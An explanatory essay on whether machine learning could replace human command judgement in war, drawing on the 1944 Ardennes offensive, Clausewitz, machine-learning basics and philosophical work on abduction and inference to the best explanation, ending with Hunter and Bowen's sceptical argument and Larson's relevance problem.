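# Can machine learning replace human command judgement in military strategy?

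## What commanders decide and how machine learning works

Command judgement is everything a senior military commander does to reach a decision: reading the situation, choosing aims and means, and accepting the risk. Since the early 2020s, scholars and officers have disagreed about whether machine learning, the family of methods behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), could take it over. Among the sceptics, Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general* that war demands abduction, the inference from evidence to an explanation, while machine learning relies on induction, the inference from past cases to further ones. They think more data and computing power would not close that gap. Optimists answer that human judgement has no special power and that machines can match or beat it. A milder version of their case, published in the online defence magazine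 War on the Rocks, is that advanced AI should at least shape what commanders decide.

### One decision and its parts

On 16 December 1944 a German offensive struck the Allied front in the Ennes, the wooded hills of Belgium and Luxembourg, where one American corps was holding seventy miles of line. General Dwight Eisenhower, the Supreme Commander, had only one airborne corps in reserve on the Continent, and its two divisions had recently come out of the Netherlands to refit at Reims. On 17 December his headquarters alerted both divisions to move. *The Winter Counteroffensives*, a chapter of Forrest Pogue's official history for the US Army, describes in detail what went into the decision.

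Eisenhower first had to work out what was happening. More than four hours after the first assault, the headquarters of General Omar Bradley, who commanded the army group under attack, still had no report of it. Captured orders that reached Bradley's staff in the early afternoon suggested an all-out attack, but for two days the Allied command thought it might be only a diversion to draw troops away from the Allies' own coming offensives. In the US National Park Service's *Dwight Eisenhower and the Battle of the Bulge*, Bradley dismisses the news and Eisenhower senses the danger at once. The difference between them is less clear in Pogue's account. Together they ordered two armoured divisions towards the Ardennes on the day of the attack, but around 18 December Eisenhower was still seriously considering a large offensive of his own, as if part of Bradley's force could deal with the Germans.

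Forecasting is a separate task, though it depends on the reading of the situation. Allied commanders had to judge how far the German armour would get before the airborne troops arrived, and whether General George Patton could turn part of his army north and attack within three days, as he promised and Eisenhower doubted. In the weeks before the battle, a wrong reading had led to a wrong forecast. Allied intelligence had located most of the German units, but it expected them to strike after the Allies had crossed the Roer, a river farther north. This was partly because the staffs believed that the cautious Field Marshal von Rundstedt was directing German strategy, when in fact Hitler was.

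Eisenhower then had to choose his ends, which means deciding which outcomes are worth what sacrifice. At a conference in Verdun on 19 December, he put stopping the German drive ahead of his wider offensive and said he was ready to yield ground in less important areas to strengthen the counterattack. With better intelligence he could have known what he stood to lose there, but he would still have had to decide how much of it to give up.

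He also had to choose a course of action, one of the alternative plans that a staff prepares for its commander. His headquarters chose to commit the reserve at Bastogne because of its good road network. By the time the divisions arrived, the situation had changed, and only one went into the town. The other went to the northern flank.

Last, somebody had to answer for the result, and Eisenhower and Bradley took full responsibility for any errors of judgement in the Ardennes. Some intelligence officers later said they had given warning. Pogue explains that such claims are hard to judge because an officer who lists everything the enemy could do will usually have listed what the enemy did. A commander has to move divisions based on one interpretation of the intelligence.

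Commanders keep reserves because they face uncertainty. In *On War*, his unfinished treatise, published by his widow from 1832, the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz held that a commander must keep forces back in proportion to that uncertainty. He also thought it senseless to hold any back beyond the decisive battle, as Prussia did in 1806 when it left 20,000 men too far away to be of use. He underestimated how well a large attack can surprise an enemy. He argued that larger moves surprise less, since newspapers usually announce the line of an invasion before the first shot, but Hitler's Ardennes attack, planned for 29 or 30 divisions, achieved complete surprise.

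### The levels of war

Clausewitz divided the conduct of war into tactics, the use of armed forces in combat, and strategy, the use of combats for the object of the war. Modern armed forces add an operational level between them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* (2022) describes a strategic level, at which force serves a political purpose; an operational level, at which commanders plan campaigns and major operations; and a tactical level, at which troops fight the battles. In this scheme, strategy connects what the state needs to achieve (ends) with how it will achieve it (ways) and the resources it will use (means).

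The operational level, the least familiar to civilians, turns strategic objectives into actions that troops can carry out. Hochfellner (2026) argues in *Operational Art In The Digital Age* that this is difficult because the efforts depend on one another. Strengthening one may win a local success but cause another to run out of strength too early. The US Army's *FM 3-0* (2022) warns that without direction from the higher levels, tactical operations become a series of unconnected actions.

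In December 1944, the defence of Bastogne was tactical, moving divisions between army groups was operational, and the advance into Germany that both served was strategic. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that these levels blur in practice, and that political necessity sometimes leads leaders at the strategic level to direct a small tactical action. The distinction still matters for judging machines, because picking targets well does not show that a system can plan a campaign, let alone judge whether the campaign is worth fighting.

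### Friction, uncertainty and genius

Both sides of the debate argue in terms that Clausewitz supplied. He thought war looks easy to people who have not seen it. "Everything is very simple in War," he wrote, "but the simplest thing is difficult." Friction is his term for the accidents, errors and resistance that separate real war from war on paper. His examples include fog that keeps a report from reaching the general and rain that turns a battalion's three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Any individual in an army can cause a delay, so friction arises everywhere, not just at a few points where a planner might allow for it. In *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, he groups these accidents with danger, bodily exertion and poor information as one "general friction".

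Clausewitz devotes a chapter to poor information. He held that many of the reports a commander receives contradict one another, even more are false, and most are doubtful. Contradictory reports at least prompt someone to check them. False reports that agree are more dangerous because each makes the others seem more credible, until the commander acts on a picture that has no basis in fact. More information does not always help. Corrections arrive one at a time, and each may cast doubt on the plan without providing enough information to form a new one, so a commander can know more than he did the day before and be less sure what to do.

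Commanders cope with all this through military genius, by which Clausewitz meant a combination of powers of mind and temperament in which none works against the rest. Two of these powers are indispensable. The first is coup d'œil (French for "glance"), the rapid discovery of a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or would reach only after long study. Soldiers had used the phrase for judging ground and timing in battle. Clausewitz extended it to the "mental eye" and thought that strategy needed it too, though less often than tactics. The second is resolution, the courage to act on that truth when facing responsibility, more than physical danger. He called it an act of feeling, and observed that many officers who showed it in junior posts lost it in senior ones, where they could see the consequences of a wrong decision.

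At the highest level of command, a general must also be a statesman. Clausewitz described war as the continuation of policy by other means, and only the government can set its political aims. He therefore held that the first and greatest judgement the statesman and general must make is what kind of war they are entering.

Clausewitz defines coup d'œil as finding a truth quickly and leaves open how a mind does so, so nothing in the definition requires a human. He agreed with Napoleon that some of a general's problems would be worthy of Newton or Euler, which suggests that calculation could help, but he added that most of the quantities involved allow only estimates of probability and call for an intuitive perception of the truth. Resolution is harder to transfer to a machine because it presupposes someone who fears being wrong.

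### Three kinds of inference

The sceptics' case rests on the distinction in logic between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction is inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. For example, if tanks can cross a river only by bridge and every bridge is down, no tank will cross. Induction is inference from observed cases to a general pattern or to further cases. Allied staffs had watched new German divisions gain experience opposite the Ardennes and then leave for busier fronts, so they inferred that the divisions arriving in December would do the same. Abduction is inference from evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it. An imminent German attack in the Ardennes would explain massed troops, bridging equipment and a captured order asking for soldiers who spoke "the American dialect".

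The inductive inference misled the Allies. Their abductive inference was also wrong, because the hypothesis that Germany was saving its armour to meet the Allied push towards the Ruhr explained most of the same facts.

### How machine learning works

A conventional program follows rules that a person wrote. In machine learning, a person writes a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure sets those numbers to fit data or to increase rewards.

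Suppose an army wants a program that detects tanks in aerial photographs. Its engineers first collect data, perhaps 100,000 photographs that people have labelled "tank" or "no tank". They then choose a formula *f* with parameters *θ* that turns a photograph *x* into a probability that it contains a tank. At the start the parameters are random and the answers worthless. A loss function *ℓ* measures how far each answer lies from the correct label *y*, and the average over all *n* photographs gives the total loss:

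$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Training lowers this number. The computer works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then shifts all of them a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here ∇*L* is the list of those slopes and *η* sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small batch of photographs, and the computer repeats the step many thousands of times. The engineers then fix the parameters, test the program on photographs that they kept out of the training, and use it on new ones. It tends to do well on photographs like those it was trained on. If all of those were taken in summer, it may fail to recognise tanks under snow.

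For some tasks, nobody can supply the correct answers in advance. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead. A program learning a board game might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and training adjusts its parameters so that moves which tend to lead to wins become more probable. This takes a great many attempts, which are easy to generate when a computer can play both sides.

### Language models

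Training a language model starts with the same procedure but a different task. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. The data are enormous quantities of text, and no one has to label them because the text already contains each next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred, so the loss is large when the model is confidently wrong.

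Developers usually then train the model further on examples of good replies, and reward it for answers that people prefer and for correct solutions to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and computer code. Models rewarded for solving checkable problems learn to write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers also connect models to tools, so that their output can start a search or run a program.

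Language models differ from the systems discussed in the early debate. An image classifier chooses among labels its designers fixed beforehand, and a game-playing program chooses among legal moves. A language model can produce any text, including an explanation of conflicting reports, a plan or an order. It can also be given a description of a situation that appears nowhere in its training data, and its answer will depend on that description even though its parameters stay the same.

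*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) is a sceptical article named after the strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It discusses "narrow" AI and "inductive machine logic", and Hunter and Bowen likewise treat machine learning and narrow AI as the same thing. Johnson's article came out in July 2022. Hunter and Bowen submitted theirs on 3 November 2022, less than four weeks before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, though the journal accepted the final version only the following July. Training a language model can reasonably be called inductive, because it fits parameters to past cases. Much of the dispute depends on whether everything the trained model then does must also be induction.

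### Four meanings of "replace"

People who ask whether a machine could replace a commander may mean quite different arrangements. Eisenhower's headquarters, for example, could have used a machine in any of four ways.

1. The machine supplies information. It merges the reports of 16 December into one picture and estimates where the German armour is. An essay on technology at every level from tactics to strategy, The Strategy Bridge's *Technology, Military Genius, and the Improbable Victory*, includes a small-unit example of this division of labour: sensors put a team leader's chance of rescuing two trapped men under fire at 10%, and he decides whether to go.
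2. The machine drafts options. It writes out several courses of action, such as sending the reserve to Bastogne, sending it to the northern flank or holding it behind the Meuse.
3. The machine recommends one option, with or without reasons, and the commander accepts or rejects it.
4. The machine decides, and the orders reach the airborne corps without any human choosing them.

Military writers often describe the human's role in terms of a "loop" of decision and action. Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, sees people moving from in the loop, where they take part in each decision, to on the loop, where the AI carries more of the responsibility, and finally falling off it because they cannot keep pace. The first three arrangements keep a commander in the loop, at least formally.

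Formal authority can overstate how much a commander actually decides. Whoever drafts the options has already ruled out every other plan. A commander with ten minutes and no way to check a recommendation may simply approve it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, makes this more likely. Johnson expects the line between machine prediction and human judgement to blur for reasons like these. The article in War on the Rocks goes further and pictures commanders as the agents of an AI whose strategies are "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible". Such a commander would still sign the order and answer for it, but the machine would have assessed the situation and chosen the plan.

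## Abductive reasoning: from evidence to explanation

A commander or machine assessing a military situation has to infer from scattered reports what the enemy is doing. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term "abduction" for this kind of reasoning, and Hunter and Bowen's case against machine command rests on the claim that war requires it. Philosophers now use the word to mean either thinking of explanations or choosing between them, and a reasoner can be good at one and poor at the other.

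### Peirce's schema

Peirce worked on abduction for over fifty years, and his readers often complain that no coherent picture emerges. His best-known version, which Igor Douven discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, has three steps:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

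Suppose an enemy's radios fall silent overnight. If the enemy were preparing an attack, the silence would be no surprise, because armies stop transmitting to hide their movements. The silence is therefore a reason to suspect an attack.

The schema is not deductively valid. Had Peirce concluded that A is true, he would have committed the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If every bridge is down, no tank will cross the river, but the absence of crossings does not prove that every bridge is down, since the tanks may have run out of fuel. Peirce concludes only that there is reason to suspect that A is true, and even this does not follow from the form of the argument alone. A magic spell on the enemy's transmitters would also make the silence a matter of course, but nobody has reason to suspect a spell.

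New information can also undo an abduction, but never a valid deduction. Douven's *Abduction* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of two friends, Tim and Harry, who have a terrible row and are later seen jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they have made up. If it then turns out that they are former business partners with money matters still to settle, the inference no longer looks safe, even though every earlier premise remains true. This is a harder problem for a commander, who may already have moved a division by the time the new information arrives.

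### Abduction and induction

Like abduction, induction goes beyond its premises, and later evidence can overturn it. According to Douven, induction appeals only to observed frequencies, whereas abduction appeals at least in part to what would explain the evidence. If 96% of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, we can infer that she speaks both without asking why so many do. Nobody has comparable statistics on people who go jogging after a row, so the inference about them depends at least in part on what would explain the jogging.

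Abduction can also draw on frequencies. Someone who has seen many elephants, all of them grey, might conclude that all elephants are grey by extrapolating, or because that would best explain why every one so far was grey. The evidence and the conclusion are the same in both cases, so an observer who sees only those cannot tell which kind of inference a person or machine used.

The philosopher of science Peter Lipton thought that the principle of extrapolation, which he calls "More of the Same" in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (Lipton, 2000), could not account for most scientific reasoning. An astronomer who finds that one star's light is shifted towards the red can extrapolate to the light of another star, but not to the conclusion that the first star is moving away, because she has not observed its motion. Lipton calls such steps from observations to the reality behind them "vertical"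 inferences. Military intelligence needs them constantly. Ten nights of radio traffic may support a forecast of traffic on the eleventh, but analysts cannot extrapolate from them to the enemy's intention, which they have not observed.

Other philosophers doubt that the two kinds of inference are separate. Gilbert Harman argued in 1965 that abduction is the more basic one. According to *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, his main thesis was that warranted enumerative induction, which projects an observed pattern onto further cases, is a special case of inferring the best explanation. On this view, an officer who has seen radio silences precede attacks is justified in expecting the next one to do the same only if some habit of the enemy explains the pattern better than coincidence does. Others treat abduction as a kind of induction, which they define as any inference that extends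 knowledge under uncertainty. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of work on abduction in language models, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) call the border "highly contentious". They assign the two the same logical profile, in that both go beyond their premises and yield conclusions that new premises can overturn.

An argument that machines can perform induction but not abduction therefore needs more support than the difference in names. Lipton's contrast between inferring a hidden cause and continuing a series is a firmer basis, because these are different tasks whatever they are called.

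### Inference to the best explanation

Harman's article also gave the modern version of abduction its name. Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* reproduces his definition, that one infers a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would. Peirce's schema involves no such comparison. It starts from one surprising fact and one hypothesis, and its conclusion is a suspicion that the hypothesis is true rather than a belief.

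Textbooks often reduce abductive reasoning to a simple rule: given some evidence and several candidate explanations, infer that the best candidate is true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the best candidate may be only "the best of a bad lot", since the truth may not be among the explanations anyone has thought of. To trust the rule, people would have to believe that they are especially good at including the true explanation among their candidates, and he saw little reason to believe that.

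Douven traces the problem to the rule drawing an absolute conclusion ("this is true") from a comparative premise ("this is better than the others"). Alan Musgrave and Lipton fix this by strengthening the premise, so that the best explanation must also be good enough in its own right, though nobody has supplied a clear standard for "good enough". Theo Kuipers instead weakens the conclusion to say only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its listed rivals. His version is easier to defend but less useful to a commander, because the hypothesis of an attack may be closer to the truth than that of a withdrawal even when both are wrong.

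In a more recent reply, *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) blames careless searching. He imagines waking to a filthy kitchen in a flat he shares with two other tenants. He is already angry with one of them, so he blames that one and never considers that the other could have made the mess. The accused tenant is a plausible culprit and the only one Davey has considered, so under the textbook rule he should believe the accusation, but he is plainly not justified in believing it. Requiring a minimum number of hypotheses would not help, because an angry man can think of seven explanations and still miss the one he should have considered.

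Davey's remedy is to compare all the easily available explanations, including those that have not yet come to mind. An explanation is easily available if a little calm thought would produce it, if it is in a textbook at hand, or if a friend in the room could supply it. General relativity was not easily available to the ancient Greeks, so we cannot blame them for leaving it out. The standard implies that a human or machine adviser who can quickly list explanations enlarges the set that a headquarters ought to consider.

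On Davey's account, people can infer the best explanation only relatively late in an inquiry, when they already know the subject well. Scientists can wait until then, but commanders often have to act on an explanation before they would be justified in believing it, so they also need to weigh what happens if it is wrong. Eisenhower's headquarters, for example, alerted its reserve before it knew whether the Ardennes attack was a diversion.

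What makes one explanation better than another is also unsettled. Lipton distinguishes the likeliest explanation, the one most probably true, from the loveliest, the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. The claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely correct but explains almost nothing. Lipton argues that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, favouring explanations that cover more facts, predict them more precisely, describe a mechanism, tie separate facts together or simplify the overall picture.

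He also shows how a well-chosen contrast can narrow down the possible explanations. Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician, wanted to know why women in his hospital were dying of childbed fever. Nearly all the cases were in one of its two maternity wards, so he asked why the fever struck there and not in the other, and dropped every explanation that applied equally to both. Medical students came straight from autopsies to examine women in the first ward only. When he had them disinfect their hands, the women there stopped catching the fever. An intelligence officer can likewise ask why the radios went quiet in one sector and not in the next, which rules out a security drill along the whole front as the explanation for the difference.

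Psychologists have found reasons both to trust and to distrust abductive reasoning. Some of the experiments that Douven reviews in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show that people overestimate the likelihood of a possible event when they can think of an explanation for it, and that in some situations they grossly overrate simple explanations. In other experiments, participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations judged probabilities more accurately. None of these studies was about war, where an opponent can arrange the evidence. A good deception plan gives the other side a simple, unifying and false explanation, so loveliness is a less reliable guide in war than in astronomy.

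### Generation and selection

Peirce called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea", but in 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that the schema introduces none. The hypothesis A already appears in the second step, so anyone who reaches that step has already thought of it. An officer who reasons "if they were preparing an attack, the silence would be a matter of course" thought of an attack before beginning the inference.

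Frankfurt considered whether Peirce meant abduction as a filter that decides which hypotheses deserve testing. Peirce did assign the testing to other kinds of inference. Deduction works out what else should be true if the hypothesis is, and induction judges the hypothesis by how many of those predictions come true. But Frankfurt rejected this reading too, because infinitely many hypotheses can account for any set of facts, as Peirce himself accepted, so the filter would exclude very little. Douven replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a hypothesis may account for a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, and that perhaps only a handful of hypotheses ever give a satisfactory explanation. He leaves it to Peirce scholars to decide whether Peirce meant that.

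Much of the confusion about abduction goes away if one treats it as two tasks, generating hypotheses and selecting among them. Peirce wrote mostly about generation, Harman mostly about selection, and Lipton about both. Salimi and colleagues adopt the two-part definition because researchers had been using one word both for tests in which a model picks the best of several explanations and for quite different tests in which it has to write one.

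Some hypotheses are much harder to generate than others. In the easiest cases, a reasoner recalls a familiar pattern that fits the evidence. The discovery of Neptune was a harder case. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each proposed that an unseen eighth planet was pulling on it, and observers soon found one. Adams and Leverrier had to propose a new planet, but they already had the concept of a planet. In the hardest cases, a reasoner invents a new kind of thing or a new theory, as Darwin did with natural selection.

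Most of what a commander has to explain is probably among the easier cases, because the explanations, such as attack, withdrawal, relief and feint, are familiar. The hard part is thinking of the right one in time and applying it to particular units on particular ground. A new weapon or way of fighting can require a new explanation.

The two tasks can also fail separately. Before the Ardennes attack, the Allies failed largely at selection, since they had thought of a German attack but expected it later and elsewhere. A staff that never considers an attack has failed at generation, and it can't correct that by weighing the other possibilities more carefully.

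Hypothesis generation is also hard to score, because several good answers usually exist. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a rule that turns 1, 10 and 100 all into 1. The rule might reverse the digits, so that 100 becomes 001, divide each number by itself, or always give 1. All three fit, so a test that accepts only one penalises good reasoning. *GEAR* instead judges a set of hypotheses by whether each fits the observations, how many new cases each makes predictions for, and how much their predictions differ. Those differences show where to look next. Applied to 0, reversing the digits gives 0, dividing the number by itself gives no answer, and the constant rule gives 1, so a single further observation would separate them. A commander can apply the same principle by sending reconnaissance where rival explanations predict different things.

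### Abduction as logic

Computer scientists have given abduction an exact form and applied it to tasks such as diagnosing faults. The program starts with a theory *T*, which is a set of statements it takes as true, an observation *O*, and a list of assumptions it may make. It looks for a set of assumptions *E* from that list that meets two conditions:

$$T\cup E\ \text{is consistent},\qquad T\cup E\models O$$

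Abductive reasoning is a search for assumptions *E* that are consistent with the theory *T* and, together with it, entail the observation *O*. This means that if *T* and *E* are true, *O* must be true as well.

A small theory might contain four statements: if the enemy is preparing an attack, its radios are silent; if the enemy is preparing an attack, bridging equipment comes forward; if the enemy is withdrawing, its radios are silent; and the enemy is not doing both at once. The program may assume an attack, a withdrawal, or both. When the radios fall silent, either assumption explains the silence, but assuming both contradicts the theory. When bridging equipment also appears, only an attack explains both observations. If patrols then find dummy tanks, no permitted assumption entails them, and the program returns no explanation. Somebody has to add a rule or a permitted assumption before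 it can find one.

This version allows no exceptions to its rules, whereas a real army may withdraw with its radios on. It treats all successful explanations as equal unless someone adds a way to rank them. It also counts some statements as explanations when they explain nothing. A correct logbook entry recording that the radios were silent entails that they were silent, but it isn't the reason they were silent. As Douven observes, hardly any philosopher of science still thinks that entailing a fact is enough to explain it.

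The search can also take a great deal of computation. *Complexity of Propositional Abduction for Restricted Sets of Boolean Functions* reports a result that Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved in 1995 for theories built from plain true-or-false statements. They showed that even deciding whether an explanation exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in that class.

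The more familiar class NP, one level down, contains problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check, such as jigsaw puzzles. In logical abduction, even checking a solution can be hard. Someone who guesses the right assumptions must still show that they entail the observation, by ruling out every case where the theory and the assumptions hold but the observation does not. The program can also make or leave out each possible assumption, so thirty of them give more than a billion combinations.

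No known algorithm solves every such problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. This limit concerns the worst cases, and problems whose theories are written in certain restricted forms are much easier. The difficulty lies in the problem itself, so it gives human staffs no advantage over computers, and both have to rely on shortcuts that usually work. The result covers only a search through assumptions that somebody has already written down.

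### Abduction as probability

Bayes' rule deals with exceptions and ranking by replacing true and false with degrees of belief. Each hypothesis *H* starts with a prior probability, which is how likely it seemed before the new evidence *E* arrived. It also has a likelihood, the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying the two and dividing by the total over all the hypotheses gives the posterior, the probability in the light of the evidence:

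$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E\mid H_j)}$$

In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, the enemy's radios fall silent, and a staff considers three explanations, defined so that only one can be true.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of silence | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Preparing an attack | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
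| Routine relief of tired units | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Withdrawal was initially judged more likely than attack, but silence is twice as likely before an attack as before a withdrawal, so attack is now the more likely explanation. Selection works well here because the staff has stated its assumptions, and anyone who disagrees can change a number and see how the result changes.

Then a patrol finds that some of the tanks opposite are dummies made of wood and canvas. The enemy would have little reason to build them under any of the three explanations, so the staff puts the chance of finding them at 0.02 under each. Every row is multiplied by the same number and then divided by the new total, so the posteriors stay at 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08, even though the staff has found something very strange.

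Now an officer suggests a fourth explanation, deception, in which the force opposite is a sham meant to hold the defenders in place while the real one gathers elsewhere. The staff gives it a prior of 0.1 and scales the other three down to share the remaining 0.9. Silence would be very likely under this hypothesis (0.95) and dummy tanks quite likely (0.5). If the two pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, the staff can multiply their probabilities.

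| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of silence | Chance of dummy tanks | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.0036 | 0.06 |
| Preparing an attack | 0.27 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.0043 | 0.08 |
| Routine relief | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0007 | 0.01 |
| Deception | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.0475 | 0.85 |

Deception has a posterior probability of about 0.85. Its exact prior hardly matters, since anything above about 0.02 would have made deception more likely than the other three hypotheses combined. The result depended on including deception in the table. Bayes' rule correctly ranked the listed hypotheses both times, but it could not have generated the fourth, deception.

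Bayes' rule also needs numbers to start from, and nobody has records of enough similar silences to calculate the 0.4 and 0.8. Lipton suggested that people fill this gap with explanatory judgement, setting their priors, and where necessary their likelihoods, partly by how well each hypothesis would explain things. Van Fraassen objected to going further and giving good explanations extra weight in the updating itself. He argued that a rule that did so would either amount to Bayes' rule or lead its user to accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Douven answers that such a rule might still be worth following if it tends to give the true hypothesis a high probability sooner. That speed could outweigh van Fraassen's objection in war, where an answer can come too late to use.

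### Adding "something else" to the list

An obvious precaution is to add a line to the table for "none of the above", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. This guarantees that the list includes the truth, because either one of the named hypotheses is true or none of them is.

Suppose the staff fills in the row by giving "something else" a prior of 0.1. It must then estimate the probability that radios would fall silent and dummy tanks appear if something else were going on, which depends on what the something else is. If that probability is 0.001, the posterior for "something else" is about 0.01. If it is 0.475, the figure for deception, the posterior is 0.85. The staff has no way to choose between these values without first thinking of deception or another specific possibility.

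Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, accept this and leave the catch-all's probabilities unspecified. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes in a restaurant. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and 20% if it does not. All five tests come back positive. The chance of that is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in three thousand for a careless one, so if she initially thought the two equally likely, carelessness is now over three million times as probable. But she begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make every result positive.

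In their scheme she takes the new hypothesis out of the catch-all, gives it a prior as if she had thought of it at the start, and applies the old evidence to it. The ratios among the earlier hypotheses don't change. The staff did the same when it scaled down its three priors to make room for deception, and attack remained 1.2 times as probable as withdrawal. So even with the catch-all left blank, a staff can rank its named explanations by probability, though it can't say how probable each one is overall.

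Under suitable conditions, ordinary Bayesian updating guarantees that a reasoner's probabilities will converge on the true hypothesis as evidence accumulates. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version does not preserve this guarantee, and offers another that keeps a form of it. Commanders rarely see enough evidence for this long-run guarantee to matter. A more immediate danger for them is that someone who invents a hypothesis after seeing the evidence can make it fit perfectly, so a careful staff would look for new evidence that could count against the deception hypothesis before relying heavily on it.

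Not everyone agrees that it is impossible to put numbers on the catch-all. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, describes someone who is given a wrapped book and has heard of novels and poetry collections but never of short stories. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the book is neither a novel nor a poetry collection, without knowing what else it could be. One can therefore know something about a possibility without being able to describe it. De Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses are often just as hard to put a number on, which is true of the attack and the withdrawal.

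An officer who knows that the opposing general is fond of tricks is in the position of the person with the book, and can reasonably give "something else" a high probability. He then has reason to send out more patrols and, as Clausewitz would have advised, to commit less of the reserve. But he still does not know where the real enemy force is, so he does not know where to send the reserve.

The table can at least help show when a hypothesis may be missing. Wenmackers and Romeijn note that people typically look for a new hypothesis when the evidence was very improbable under all the old ones. Before deception was added to the list, the chance of seeing both the silence and the dummy tanks was 0.48 × 0.02, or just under 1%. A low probability is not enough by itself, because any sufficiently detailed report is improbable, such as one giving the exact minute each radio went quiet. Evidence that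 fitted the old hypotheses better must also have seemed possible beforehand. Wenmackers and Romeijn mention statistical scores that could help with that judgement, but they leave the decision to look for a new hypothesis outside their model.

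## The argument that machine learning cannot command

A headquarters looking at silent radios and dummy tanks needs somebody to think of deception. The case that Hunter and Bowen make against a machine doing so appeared online in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in August 2023. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Command decisions in war rest on abduction.
2. Machine learning rests on induction.
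3. Neither form of inference can stand in for the other.
4. Therefore, more data or computing power will not produce a machine commander.

A larger archive of past battles or a faster computer would improve a machine's induction, but if the third premise is true, no amount of induction can produce abduction.

Hunter and Bowen apply their argument to tactics as well as strategy, unlike some sceptics, who concede tactics to machines. In a note, they cite Adam Aycock and William Glenney, who wrote that the Go-playing program AlphaGo "ain't warfare, and it ain't strategy" but seemed willing to grant AI some tactical skill. Hunter and Bowen call this "not pessimistic enough", because Aycock and Glenney do not examine the logic by which AI reaches decisions. One topic listed for a later interview with Hunter and Bowen, Angry Planet's *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions*, is "Targeting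 things is a command decision", which would extend the argument to the choice of what to shoot at.

The premises are only about machine learning, so they might not apply to a machine built on other principles. Hunter and Bowen respond in another note that "general" AI exists only in science fiction and that no known research programme could lead to it. OpenAI and DeepMind had already said they aimed to build general AI, so Hunter and Bowen must mean that such research would fail, which is part of what the optimists dispute.

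Hunter and Bowen submitted the article just before ChatGPT appeared, but the final version cites two items from 2023 on newer systems. One is about a military product from the software company Palantir, and the other is a paper on generative models that train on their own output.

The title plays on the Major-General's song in Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Pirates of Penzance*, whose singer knows a great deal about everything except modern war. Kitsch is art that pleases by formula and leaves out whatever would spoil the effect. The title's closing phrase, "kitsch visions of war", thus suggests a picture of war with decisive battles and clear screens but without friction, politics or an enemy with his own plans. Hunter and Bowen accuse AI optimists of being selective about wargames, since many games played by hand avoid "battle-centrism" and try hard to simulate friction. They also think that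 many defence and government leaders hold a false view of war as well as of AI. This charge is separate from the logical argument, since someone could have a kitsch picture of war and still be right about what machines can do.

### Larson and the problem of relevance

In their acknowledgements, Hunter and Bowen credit *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the philosopher and programmer Erik Larson, with the "initial spark" for their article. *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences*, a sympathetic review in Mind Matters, explains Larson's argument about abduction.

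Suppose some documents vanish from a safe-deposit box. A corrupt bank official may have stolen them, or a relative who got access to the box. The documents may have spontaneously burst into flames, the owner may have hidden them and then lost his memory, or space aliens may have them. The possible explanations are endless, and more evidence does not solve the problem, because a fact that clears the official may suggest new explanations. People manage because they consider only relevant explanations, so they suspect the official and never think of the local zookeeper. The reviewer concludes that nobody knows how to program abductive reasoning, because nobody knows how to program a sense of relevance.

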